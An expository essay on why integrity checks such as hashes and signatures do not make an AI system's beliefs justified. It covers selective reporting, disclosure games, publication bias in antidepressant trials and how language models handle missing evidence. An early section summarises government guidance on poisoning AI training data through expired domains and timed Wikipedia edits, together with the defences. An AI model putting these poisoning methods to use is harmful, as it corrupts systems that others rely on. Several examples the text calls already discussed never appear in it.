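# Why data integrity does not guarantee justified belief in AI systems

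## What data integrity guarantees and what a justified belief needs

Data integrity means that data have undergone no unauthorised alteration since they were recorded or issued. Engineers have good tools for checking it. But an AI system that receives only data that pass the check can still reach a false conclusion, or one that its data do not support, because somebody or something chose which data it received, a problem much older than computers.

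Suppose an accountancy firm is hiring a bookkeeper, and one applicant sends a letter in which her former manager writes that she was never late in four years. The manager did write the letter, nobody has altered it since, and the claim is true, but he left out that he dismissed her over errors in the accounts. The firm phones him to confirm his signature, concludes that she is a dependable bookkeeper and hires her. A more experienced recruiter, knowing what such letters usually contain, might have been suspicious that the reference didn't mention bookkeeping, but no check on the paper or the signature could have raised that suspicion.

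### Integrity, authenticity, provenance and completeness

The manager's letter has integrity because it is as he left it. It also has authenticity, which the *authenticity* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's online glossary first defines as "the property that data originated from its purported source". Under the stricter definition in the Society of American Archivists' *authenticity* entry, a record must be both genuine and free from tampering, and a signature is the fundamental test.

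Provenance is the recorded history of where data came from and what people or programs did to them. The letter's provenance is that the manager typed it on Monday, a clerk scanned it on Tuesday, and the applicant uploaded it on Friday. A stated collection is complete if nothing relevant is missing from it. The applicant's personnel file would be complete if it held every appraisal and warning. Her letter has integrity, authenticity and a clean provenance, but it is a very incomplete account of her work.

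Hashes and digital signatures establish the integrity and authenticity of computer files. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, its hash. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash, so a recipient who recomputes the hash and gets the published value knows that the file is unchanged. To sign a file, the sender transforms its hash with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file is unchanged and that the key's holder signed it.

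Shirey (2007) points out in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* that these checks detect changes but do not prevent them. How well they detect changes depends on the mechanism they use. His example is a parity check, a single extra bit that records whether a message contains an odd or even number of ones. It catches a change to one bit but misses a change to two.

A limit of a different sort matters more for AI systems. A check on each item that arrives cannot reveal an item that never arrived. Shirey separates the integrity of a single packet of data from the integrity of a stream of packets, which takes extra machinery to detect that someone has deleted, inserted or reordered packets along the way. Some protocols even exploit the difference. In the "dual signature" of an early card-payment system, the sender hashes two messages separately and signs both hashes together, so that a recipient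 can verify one message without seeing the other. That is a sensible way to keep a card number from a shop. It also means that a flawless integrity check is compatible, by design, with the recipient seeing half of what the sender signed. (Proofs that a log is complete do exist, and they come up with signed photographs and tool results.)

### What integrity checks keep out

Forged and altered inputs are a real danger to AI systems, and attackers can create them cheaply. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and partner agencies in the United States, Britain and New Zealand describe an attack called split-view poisoning. Large collections of training images, such as LAION-2B and COYO-700M, include material hosted on other people's websites. When the domain name of one of those sites expires, anyone can buy it and put different content at the listed address. Gaining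 control of enough of a dataset to do damage often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M.

A hash is a very good remedy here. The curator records each item's hash when adding it to the list, and anyone who later downloads the item discards it if its hash does not match the recorded one. If a developer skips this check, even an attacker with almost no budget is a threat.

The same guidance describes a case in which hashing comes too late. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month, at known times. An attacker can edit pages shortly before a snapshot, so that it captures the edits before other editors notice them. The agencies cite an analysis according to which up to 6.5% of Wikipedia is vulnerable to this. A hash of the snapshot would still match, because the bad edits were there before anyone computed it. The agencies instead recommend that collectors randomise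 the order of snapshots, or freeze edits long enough for people to review them. Pages gathered automatically from the open web often have no trusted original to hash.

So integrity checks protect data from tampering after someone has vouched for it. This matters a lot because no later reasoning about the data is safe without that protection. If anybody could have rewritten the manager's letter, the firm would not even know that the applicant was punctual.

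### How official bodies define data integrity

Official definitions of data integrity differ in scope. NIST lists four, all concerning change. Three cover only unauthorised alteration, while the fourth also covers destruction and loss, and includes accidents. Shirey uses the fourth definition's wording and explains that it concerns the constancy of data values. He excludes the information the values represent, which he covers under "correctness integrity", and the trustworthiness of their source, which he calls "source integrity".

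The NIST glossary's separate entry for *integrity* lists more than twenty definitions. Most again cover only whether something has been changed. The definition from US federal law also includes authenticity. Another definition is "quality of being complete and unaltered", and another concerns preserving the "original quality and accuracy" of data. For positioning and navigation services, integrity measures how far one can trust the information to be correct.

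Drug manufacturing uses a still wider standard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines data integrity as "completeness, consistency, and accuracy of data", according to Technology Networks' *The Latest in Data Integrity Best Practices*. Its inspectors want to know who recorded a value, whether they recorded it at the time, and whether it is right. The IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, gives a broad and a narrow definition under *Data Integrity*. The broad one, from a US government cybersecurity source, requires data to be "complete, intact, and trusted", while the narrow one, from an industrial standard, requires only that values stay constant. The joint guidance on AI data takes its definition from the US intelligence agencies, which define data integrity as the degree to which data can be trusted, given their history and their fit with other data.

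In AI, the meaning of "data integrity" is less settled than it can appear. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) mentions integrity as part of security, alongside confidentiality and availability, and defines accuracy separately, as closeness to the true values. Lee (2026), in *AI Integrity*, reports that the framework uses "data integrity" to mean the accuracy and completeness of training data, but the framework contains no such definition.

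Part of the gap between data integrity and justified belief therefore depends on how data integrity is defined. Suppose a factory manager who is authorized to edit a batch record deletes the failed tests from it and then signs it. The record lacks data integrity by the FDA's definition, but by Shirey's it has had integrity since the manager signed it.

From here on, "data integrity" means only that nobody has altered the data without authorisation. Accuracy and completeness are treated as separate properties. Hashes and signatures can establish integrity in this narrow sense, but no calculation on a file alone can show that a measurement in it was accurate or that nobody left out a relevant one. A wider definition would shrink the gap between data integrity and justified belief but would not close it, because completeness is always relative to some collection. A batch record can contain every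 test on a batch of a drug, but whether the drug is safe may still depend on what happened to patients.

### Belief, justification and what can defeat it

Here, an AI system's "belief" means a state that works like a belief, in that the system asserts the claim, reasons from it and acts on it. Suppose an AI travel assistant processes an airline's email about a new departure time. It believes in this sense that the flight leaves at nine if it gives nine as the departure time, works out when its user must leave home, and books the taxi to match. This definition leaves open the disputed question of whether such a state is real belief.

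A belief is justified when it is well supported, and neither truth nor confidence is enough to make it so. A doctor who believes that a wrist is broken because the X-ray shows a fracture has a justified belief. If she believed it because of a dream, her belief would be unjustified even if the wrist were broken. On most theories, a justified belief can also be false. For example, a traveller may believe that her train leaves at 10:15 because she has read the current timetable on the station wall, when the operator cancelled the train five minutes ago. Most theories count her belief as justified, but a minority of philosophers hold that a false belief can at best be excusable.

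Theories also differ on where justification comes from, which matters for AI systems whose inputs are genuine but one-sided. Some theories hold that justification depends on the believer's evidence, and others that it depends on how reliably the believer's method leads to the truth. Suppose someone gives an AI system ten genuine studies in favour of a drug and withholds ten against it, leaving no trace. On an evidence-based theory, the system's belief that the drug works may well be justified, though wrong. On a reliability-based theory, the belief is unjustified, because accepting whatever an interested party hands over is a poor method. The accountancy firm's belief is badly supported on either view, because punctuality is weak evidence of skill with accounts.

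A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. If the traveller hears an announcement that her train will not run, she has a reason to think her belief is false. Philosophers call this a rebutting defeater. If a guard tells her instead that the timetable on the wall is last year's, she loses her reason for believing the 10:15 time but gains no reason to think it is false. This is an undercutting defeater. Information about how someone chose a set of documents is often an undercutting defeater. If the firm had learned that the manager never mentions poor work in a reference, the absence of complaints in the letter would no longer have been evidence of good work.

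Much of what people believe rests on testimony, a source's statement that they take as a reason to believe what it says. The firm relies on testimony when it accepts the manager's word that the applicant was never late. His signature proves that he made the statement, but philosophers disagree about what more the firm needs before it is justified in believing him.

AI systems often get testimony through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program fetches passages from a collection and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) uses them to answer a question. When an employee asks her company's assistant about parental leave, for example, the search program ranks the passages of the staff handbook by how well they match her question and gives the model the top three. All three may be authentic and unaltered, but if the exception for part-time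 staff is in the fourth-ranked passage, the model never receives it.

### Three ways in which genuine inputs mislead

Standard security vocabulary has no good word for what happens to that model. Shirey defines deception as a circumstance or event that may lead someone to receive false data and believe it is true, but the model received no false data. Genuine inputs can mislead it through selection, lost context or missing counterevidence.

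A selection rule is the procedure, known or unknown, that decides which true items reach the system. A landlord with forty reviews who forwards only the five kindest has applied such a rule. The five are selected evidence, meaning true items that reached the reader because of the conclusion they favour. Some authors call this filtered evidence. A rule can also slant the data unintentionally. NIST observes that statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples and can occur without prejudice. The joint guidance asks for training data that represent "the totality of the information relevant to any given topic", which a hash cannot verify. In the coin-flip reports, selection is the only effect, and one can calculate the odds. The true posts arranged to suggest a false story add the effect of order. In the debates with verified quotations, the debaters choose which quotations to present.

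Context is lost when an item arrives without the information needed to interpret it. A temperature of 38.5 °C suggests a fever in a person but is normal for a dog, so a record that omits the species can mislead. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners treat missing metadata, the notes on how and why someone collected the data, as a separate risk. NIST warns that datasets can become detached from their original context or go out of date. The medical records and the signed photographs are both examples of lost context.

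Counterevidence is evidence against a conclusion, whether or not the system has seen it. It can be missing because a slanted selection rule excluded it, or because a laboratory lost the file or never published the result. The drug trials and the tobacco research show how such gaps can make a body of genuine studies misleading, and one-sided retrieval can do the same to a language model's inputs.

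The categories overlap because the manager selected what to write, and the dismissal he left out is counterevidence. They are still worth separating because each problem needs a different fix. A reader who knows the selection rule can sometimes correct for it without seeing another document. Restoring lost context requires more information about the items already supplied, and somebody has to look beyond the supplied data to find missing counterevidence.

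## True reports of coin flips: how the choice of what to report changes what follows

Coin flips are a useful first case because we can calculate exactly how much the choice of reports matters. In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, Zack Davis considers a coin that lands Heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. A listener initially thinks these two possibilities are equally likely. After ten flips, a reporter who never says anything false tells the listener that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up Heads.

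If the reporter had picked flips 4, 6 and 9 before the first toss and would have reported them however they landed, the listener could treat them as flips she watched herself. Heads is twice as likely from the Heads-biased coin as from the Tails-biased one, so three Heads multiply the odds by eight. She should give odds of 8:1 for the Heads-biased coin, a probability of 0.89.

Now suppose he reports every Heads and only Heads. The seven flips he didn't mention must have been Tails. Each of the three Heads doubles the odds and each of the seven Tails halves them, so the listener ends at odds of 1:16, a probability of 0.06.

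The message is identical and true in both cases. The difference between 0.89 and 0.06 comes entirely from how he chose which flips to report, and no signature would show that.

### Updating on the report

Davis took the coin from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), where he worries about a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer must say only true things but can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If the buyer takes every such sign at face value, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make her believe whatever he likes.

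Yudkowsky's answer is that the buyer should update on the fact that this arguer, following some procedure, chose to mention the stamp. In general, the listener needs the probability of receiving this report if a given hypothesis is true:

P(report | hypothesis) = Σ P(outcome | hypothesis) × P(report | outcome)

The sum runs over every possible outcome, which for ten flips means all 1,024 complete sequences of Heads and Tails. The first factor describes the coin and the second describes the selection rule. The listener should calculate the sum for each hypothesis and multiply her odds by the ratio of the two results.

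If the reporter fixed the three flips in advance, every sequence with Heads in those places leads to the report, and the sums come to 8/27 for the Heads-biased coin and 1/27 for the other. If he reports all Heads and only Heads, just one sequence leads to it. The sums are then 8/59,049 and 128/59,049, which gives the 1:16. (A reporter who knows which coin it is may let that influence his choice. The second factor then has to depend on the hypothesis as well as the outcome.)

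The Monty Hall problem works the same way. A game show contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides $100,000, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. Whether she should switch to door 3 depends on how the host decides what to open, even though she sees the same empty room in each case. If he always opens an empty room that she didn't pick, she should switch, because he was certain to open door 2 if the money is behind door 3 but had only an even chance of doing so if it is behind door 1. If he always opens door 2 regardless of where the money is, the two remaining doors are equally good. If he opens a door only when she has picked the money, she should stay with door 1.

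### When the listener does not know the rule

Listeners seldom know the selection rule, but they can still calculate what a report implies by assigning a probability to each of several possible rules. Suppose the listener assigns 50% to each of two rules. Under the first, the reporter picked three flips at random and reported how they landed. Under the second, he reported every flip that landed Heads and no others. There are 120 ways to pick three flips out of ten, so a reporter picking at random would choose flips 4, 6 and 9 one time in 120.

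| Selection rule | P(report) if Heads-biased | P(report) if Tails-biased |
|---|---|---|
| Three flips at random | 1/120 × 8/27 = 0.00247 | 1/120 × 1/27 = 0.00031 |
| All Heads and only Heads | 8/59,049 = 0.00014 | 128/59,049 = 0.00217 |
| Average of the two | 0.00130 | 0.00124 |

The odds are about 1.05:1, a probability of 0.51. Three true reports of Heads have left her almost exactly where she started.

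The report is evidence about the reporter as well as the coin, so her answer depends on which reporting rules she considers. If she replaces the random picker with a reporter who had chosen flips 4, 6 and 9 beforehand, she ends at 0.88, because that rule makes this exact message far more likely than the all-Heads rule does.

A more ordinary strategy for a reporter who wants her to believe the coin is Heads-biased is to mention any three Heads he can find. This message is informative only because the Tails-biased coin fails to produce three Heads in ten flips about 30% of the time. Her probability that the coin is Heads-biased rises to just 0.59. With fifty flips, both coins would almost certainly produce at least three Heads, so the message would give her almost no evidence.

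Learning the reporter's rule can therefore defeat a belief in two ways. A listener might at first take the three Heads at face value. If she then learns that the reporter looks for Heads to mention, she has an undercutting defeater, because she loses most of her reason for favouring the Heads-biased coin. If she learns that he mentions every Heads, she also has a rebutting defeater, because his silence about the other seven flips is strong evidence for Tails.

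Davis points out that a listener who knows the rule for choosing what to report and calculates correctly is never misled by it, but a listener who is wrong about the rule can make large errors. These errors get worse as the number of true items grows. In his example, a coin that lands Heads 99% of the time produces around a hundred Tails in ten thousand flips. Suppose the listener thinks the coin lands either 99% Heads or 99% Tails, and believes the reporter is impartial. Each reported Tails multiplies the odds for the wrong coin by 99, so three bring her to nearly a million to one, and the reporter has about 97 more to report.

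Outside coin flips, false theories usually have some true facts in their favour too, though fewer than better theories. Consulting more reporters helps if only a few of them slant their reports, because those reports will stand out from the rest. It helps much less if all the reporters have the same reason to leave the same things out. Davis illustrates this with nine facts, of which three favour a "Green" party, three favour a "Blue" party and three favour neither. Under social pressure, each honest resident of a Green city reports only one Blue fact for every three Green ones. Together the residents mention all nine facts, but they mention the Blue ones only a third as often as the others.

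This scores 3.03 on Davis's measure of how evenly people discuss the facts, compared with 3.17 for full discussion and 2.58 when partisans suppress the Blue facts entirely. A commenter reasonably doubted the measure, since hiding every fact on one side seems worse than having three fewer facts. Davis warns readers not to take his made-up assumptions too seriously. As a remedy, he suggests that reporters tell listeners how they choose what to report, writing that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". Courts instead use a second arguer with the opposite motive. Yudkowsky adds that nobody should use selection as an excuse to ignore every unwelcome argument.

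### When silence is bad news

Economists have studied listeners who know that a speaker is choosing what to report. In the games that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed in 1981, a sender has evidence he can withhold but cannot forge. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) describes the classical result, called unravelling, in which the sender ends up revealing everything.

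Suppose a used laptop is equally likely to be worth $100, $200 or $300, depending on its battery, and the seller has a battery certificate that he can show or withhold. Buyers pay what they expect the laptop to be worth. If every seller withheld his certificate, buyers would offer $200, so the owner of a $300 laptop shows his. Buyers then expect a silent seller's laptop to be worth $100 or $200, and they offer $150. The owner of a $200 laptop now has a reason to show his certificate too. That leaves only sellers of $100 laptops silent, so buyers offer $100 to anyone who doesn't show a certificate.

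The argument also covers claims that are true but vague. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) describes a version by Milgrom and John Roberts in which a sceptical buyer reads "not more than 30% fat" as "exactly 30% fat". A seller gains nothing by being vague with such a buyer. If the buyer is naive, there is an equilibrium in which the seller makes vague claims. An equilibrium is a stable pattern in which nobody gains by changing what they do.

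So in theory, a suspicious listener can get the whole truth from a self-interested speaker who chooses which evidence to report, without seeing the rest. But this depends on conditions that often fail.

The listener has to know that the evidence exists. Suppose half of all laptop sellers never had the battery tested and can't prove that they didn't. Some sellers are now silent because they have no certificate to show. By the same steps as before, tested sellers of $300 and $200 laptops still show their certificates, but the tested seller of a $100 laptop stays silent. Buyers can't tell him from the untested sellers, so they offer him $175. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes the common finding that unravelling fails when it is uncertain how much evidence the sender has and he cannot prove that he lacks more.

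A listener may also not know there is anything to ask about. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) models a diner who is unaware that restaurants have ratings. A restaurant with a poor rating can safely withhold it, because the diner draws no conclusion from its absence. An AI system is in much the same position when it receives five documents and no description of the archive they came from.

The listener must also know what the speaker wants. In *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021), the buyer doesn't know how much the seller profits from a sale. The seller's silence could mean that the product is bad but profitable, or that it is good but the seller would rather not sell it.

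Sometimes full disclosure does not benefit the speaker, even when the listener is sophisticated. In an example from Ali and colleagues, a customer could prove to a monopolist exactly what a product is worth to her, but she has no reason to because the monopolist would charge her that amount. They also list disclosure costs among the known obstacles to full disclosure. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) shows that a seller may gain by withholding information about quality if the buyer can purchase only whole units, since she then cannot adjust her order slightly with every change in belief.

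Finally, the sender may not have room to show everything. A journalist has limited column space, and a lawyer has only a few hours in court. Silence about the rest then proves little, because even a sender with excellent evidence would have to leave most of it out.

### What people do with selected evidence

In experiments, people are sceptical of selected evidence, but usually not sceptical enough. Jin, Luca and Martin ran a simple disclosure game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Senders disclosed favourable and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers didn't treat silence as a bad sign, at least without repeated feedback.

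A newer experiment separates hiding evidence from choosing the most favourable evidence to show. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, recruited 414 students at Columbia and New York University and assigned each to be a sender or a receiver for thirty rounds. An urn was red or yellow with equal probability. In the red urn, 45% of the balls carried the letter A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D. The yellow urn had the same percentages in reverse order. The sender saw the urn's colour and N balls drawn from it, then showed the receiver up to K of them. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more for higher estimates, and receivers earned more for accurate ones.

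Senders could show up to K of their N balls, where K was one or three and N was either equal to K, ten or fifty. When they could show every ball, they showed only about two-thirds of them. When they had ten or fifty to choose from, they showed nearly as many as allowed, and mostly good ones. Requiring senders to show K balls would therefore change little when N is ten or fifty.

Receivers who saw an A were less confident that the urn was red when the sender had more balls to choose from. When the sender had only one ball, an A made the red urn 82% likely, and receivers guessed 82% on average. With fifty draws, even a yellow urn almost always yields at least one A, so if every sender showed the best ball, an A would leave the chance of red at about 50%. Receivers guessed 64% on average.

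Some of that gap was reasonable, because a minority of senders in each version of the game avoided deceiving people. When the urn was yellow, they often showed their worst balls, even though it cost them money. They made up 17% of senders when three balls were shown out of fifty. Farina and colleagues allowed for these senders by comparing each guess with the best response to what senders had done. With fifty balls to choose from, guesses were still 10 to 12 points too high on a 100-point scale.

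Receivers made mistakes of similar size about hidden and selected evidence, but selection did more harm because it was much more common. Farina and colleagues can explain the pattern with a mixture of sophisticated receivers and naive ones who take what they see at face value. All of these students knew N and K, whereas newspaper readers don't know how many stories the editor rejected, and there is no particular reason to expect them to do better.

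Two related experiments suggest that people's scepticism can be narrow. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose two attributes of something instead of one. They expected that revealing only one would make receivers suspicious about the other, so they disclosed more bad news, but receivers did not become more suspicious. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, added a public clue about the hidden information. When the clue was favourable, receivers viewed silence more favourably and senders disclosed less. Receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the clue.

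### Favourable evidence that lowers belief

In the all-Heads case, three true reports of Heads lowered a sceptical listener's probability that the coin was biased towards Heads from 0.5 to 0.06. This can be rational, though it looks irrational at first, because an argument for a conclusion can count against it if the listener expected the speaker to have a stronger one.

*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) studied this with a contest over five hidden sticks, each one to nine inches long. One contestant wants a judge to think the average length is above five inches, the other wants the opposite, and each reveals one stick. Taken at face value, a six-inch stick from the first contestant is evidence for long sticks. But a judge who expects him to reveal his longest stick will conclude that none is longer than six inches. If each length was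 equally likely for each stick, the expected average then drops to about 3.8 inches.

In the model by Barnett and colleagues, the speaker can give weight to both being informative and being persuasive. The listener takes the evidence at face value if the weight on persuasion is zero, but weak evidence can backfire if that weight is positive. Linglib's *Weak Evidence Effect*, a summary of the data on Hawkins's website, reports that 67% of participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. In that group, weak evidence moved judgments in the opposite direction from what the contestant wanted, to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral.

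This probably isn't the whole explanation for weak arguments that backfire. In an earlier study, people who received weak evidence for a Republican election win rated it at 56.3 out of 100, while those who received none rated it at 64.8, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2013). The researchers thought a weak reason draws attention away from all the other reasons. In their abstract, reproduced in the post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, they report that a second experiment ruled out the possibility that participants were inferring there was no stronger evidence. So people can lower their belief for a good reason or a bad one, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

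### Language models as listeners

The obvious test is to have a language model play the receiver in a game like Farina's, with different values of N and K. Nobody seems to have published this test, though several studies come close.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had models act as the court in real trials from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. The models received the evidence in three rounds, with either the most or the least incriminating items first. GPT-5 and other large models came fairly close to Bayesian updating without being told to, though with predictable errors, and small models did worse. The models had seen all the evidence by the last round, so the study tested how they handle the order of evidence but not whether they allow for missing items.

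In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) built a game in which one model sends another a mix of verifiable and unverifiable claims. The receiver must also allow for false claims, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of selection.

AI Paper Notes' *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* summarises a 2025 conference paper in which models sensibly discounted self-interested speakers in controlled tests. The models mostly failed to do this with real sponsored YouTube videos. The correlation that measured their vigilance was below 0.2, and a simple change to the prompt raised it only to 0.31. If this holds more widely, models can reason about a speaker's motives but often don't unless the situation makes the motive obvious.

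Models may find it inherently hard to notice that something is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could detect what someone had removed from a text. They did poorly, and did worse when there were fewer omissions. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved performance substantially. The proposed explanation is that attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one part of a text to another, has nothing to process where text is missing.

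These were models from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may well do better. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that check AI-written clinical notes. A panel reviewed the errors these judges had flagged and confirmed 32.2% of the alleged wrong doses, but only 6.1% of the alleged omissions. A judge can quote a wrong dose from the note, which it can't do with an omission. The placeholder trick doesn't help a listener facing a selective reporter, because anyone who could mark the gaps would already know where they were.

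### Demski's argument that the sum can be impossible

Everything so far assumes that the listener can carry out the calculation, given enough care. Abram Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, argues that she sometimes can't, even if the speaker is honest and easy to predict from one statement to the next. His claim is that no Bayesian listener can meet all four of these conditions:

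- She has a rich hypothesis space. For any list of statements that a computer program could print out one after another, she gives some probability to the speaker reciting that list.
- She believes the speaker is honest. He may leave things out, but if he claims X, she is certain of X. In symbols, P(X | speaker claims X) = 1 whenever she thinks there is some chance that he will claim X.
- Her beliefs are minimally consistent, meaning that the probabilities she gives to a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
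- Her beliefs are computable, so that a program could work out the probability she gives to any statement.

In the proof sketch, a speaker recites the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A program can print these theorems, so the listener gives some probability from the start to the hypothesis that he is reciting them. After enough of its distinctive predictions come true, she is more than 50% confident in it. She is then more than 50% confident that any given theorem will eventually appear in the recital. Because she trusts the speaker, she must already give each theorem a probability above 50%, including theorems he won't reach for a billion years. By minimal consistency, she must give each theorem's negation a probability below 50%.

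If her beliefs were computable, a program could therefore sort theorems from statements that the axioms disprove by checking whether her probability is above or below one half. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for every such statement, so her beliefs cannot be computable.

Demski labels the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)", and he isn't sure the argument works exactly as he sketched it. The first condition may need strengthening so that the listener gives some probability to the theorems arriving in one particular order. A commenter suggested that this already follows, since a listener who considers programs will consider one that prints the theorems in that order.

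Demski also considers the objection that no real speaker is perfectly honest. He replies that if the listener thinks perfect honesty is even possible, her beliefs conditional on it would be uncomputable, which seems about as bad. She could avoid this problem by never treating any observation as perfect evidence for anything. Demski dislikes this solution but admits he has no strong argument against it.

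Another objection is that the example comes from logic and has little to do with ordinary evidence. Demski answers that the proof uses hardly any logic, and that even with much simpler hypotheses, working out what a report implies can take an impractical amount of computation. A defender of Bayesian reasoning can say that it describes an ideal that real reasoners should approach as closely as they can. He replies that finite reasoners need principles of their own, because correcting an inconsistency arbitrarily may not bring them closer to the ideal.

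Some commenters thought the argument was not really about selected evidence. One blamed the honesty condition, which covers everything the speaker will ever say, and suggested that a weaker condition, covering only the next thousand steps for instance, might be manageable. Another thought the problem was predicting the speaker's whole future output, whether or not he was honest. Demski conceded in the discussion that, as research, the result would be better framed as a limit on a particular way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. In the essay, he says that the usual Bayesian treatment still seems compelling in practice and that he has no convincing everyday example of it failing.

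The impossibility result has limited bearing on real systems. A computer produces a language model's beliefs, so they are computable, and the model must fail at least one of the other conditions. It very likely fails more than one, for the mundane reason that models can contradict themselves when a user rewords a question.

Demski describes a practical difficulty that matters more. A selection process is often easy to run forwards, from the facts to the reports, but very hard to reverse. For ten coin flips the sum has 1,024 terms, but for a hundred it has about 10^30. Coin flips allow a shortcut, because usually only the number of Heads matters. A company's emails don't, so a system that receives twenty of them cannot sum over every archive that might have produced those twenty, even if it has an exact description of how a lawyer chose them.

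## Drug trials and tobacco research: genuine studies from a record with gaps

Readers who suspect that a set of documents leaves something out usually have no fuller set to compare it with. For antidepressants they have one, because the FDA has its own record of the trials that manufacturers ran to get these drugs approved, including trials that no journal published. Comparing that record with the journals gives a measure of publication bias, the tendency for a study's result to influence whether and how it is published.

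### What the FDA saw and what the journals printed

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application. It has to say in advance what the main outcome is and how it will analyse the data. Afterwards it hands over the results and the raw data, and the FDA's statisticians run their own analysis. The company therefore can't drop a trial with bad results from this record.

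In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues used the FDA's reviews to list 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They looked for a journal article on each trial and contacted the manufacturer when they couldn't find one.

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published, agreeing with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgment | Not published |
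|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive. A reader of the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) looked positive.

The journal articles also made the drugs look stronger than they were. Researchers often express a drug's advantage over placebo as an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average results divided by the spread of results among patients. An effect size of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The overall effect size was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the FDA's full data. The articles exaggerated the effect sizes of individual drugs by 11% to 69%.

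Each drug still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs*, a later review of 522 trials that also searched for unpublished data, found that all 21 drugs beat placebo, though mostly with modest effects. An AI system that had read only the journals would have correctly concluded that the drugs work but overestimated their effects by about a third.

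The comparison doesn't show whether trials went unpublished because companies didn't submit articles or because editors rejected them. The count of unpublished trials is probably a little high, because Turner and colleagues ignored articles that covered several trials.

### Missing trials and recast results

The 22 missing trials and the 11 recast ones misled readers in different ways. When a trial goes unpublished, every published article can still be an accurate and complete account of its own trial, and even the most thorough check of those articles would find nothing wrong.

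In the 11 recast trials, the drug had failed on the main outcome, but the article presented a favourable result as if it had been the main one. Nine of the articles left out the failed result and two played it down. Suppose a company plans to judge a drug by patients' mood after eight weeks. Mood doesn't improve, but sleep does, and the article opens its results with sleep. The sleep figures may be accurate, but a trial with many outcomes will often produce a good one by luck. If a useless drug is tested on twenty unrelated outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance.

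A recast article would match the publisher's hash just as an honest one would. A reader who had the original plan could catch the switch by comparing the two documents, but even a close reading of the published articles won't reveal a trial that none of them mentions.

Both problems had a large effect. If the 11 recast articles had agreed with the FDA, 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have looked positive. So the missing trials alone raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, and the recasting raised it to 94%. The two problems also inflated the average effect size, in much the same proportions. On the FDA's figures, the average was 0.31 for all trials and 0.37 for the published ones. On the articles' own figures, it was 0.41.

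A reader who knew these numbers could have adjusted their confidence in the articles, just as a listener who knows how a reporter selects coin flips can adjust for the selection. Of the 48 articles that looked positive, 37 described trials that the FDA also judged positive. A reader could therefore have been about 77% confident that the FDA had judged the trial in a positive-looking article positive, but nobody could have worked out that figure from the journals.

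Recasting also happens outside antidepressant trials. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) cites a finding that about 60% of abstracts contained "spin" in a sample of trials whose main result was not significant. It also cites an experiment in which spin made cancer specialists more likely to rate a treatment as beneficial, so expertise offers little protection.

### What trial registration adds

Reporting has since improved. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journals published all 15. Of the other 15, six were never published and seven were published with their disappointing results clearly reported, compared with roughly one in ten such trials for the older drugs.

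The remaining two trials appeared only in a joint article that combined their data. The article used a different method from the FDA's for handling patients who dropped out, and the combined result was positive. With the FDA's method, it would not have been significant. The separate results of the two trials first appeared on the fifth page of the results section.

The effect size for the newer drugs was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data. This gap was half the earlier one, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They found no reporting bias for the two newest drugs. For vilazodone, however, only two of the FDA's seven trials appeared in the journals. Both were positive, and the five missing trials were all negative.

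Public registration is one likely reason for the improvement. Researchers who register a trial state publicly, before it starts, what they will test and which outcomes they will measure. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but many researchers ignored it until leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only registered trials. A 2007 US law then required registration for many trials and called for a public database of their results. Turner and colleagues think these changes mattered a lot, though they note that lawsuits and publicity might have brought much of the improvement anyway.

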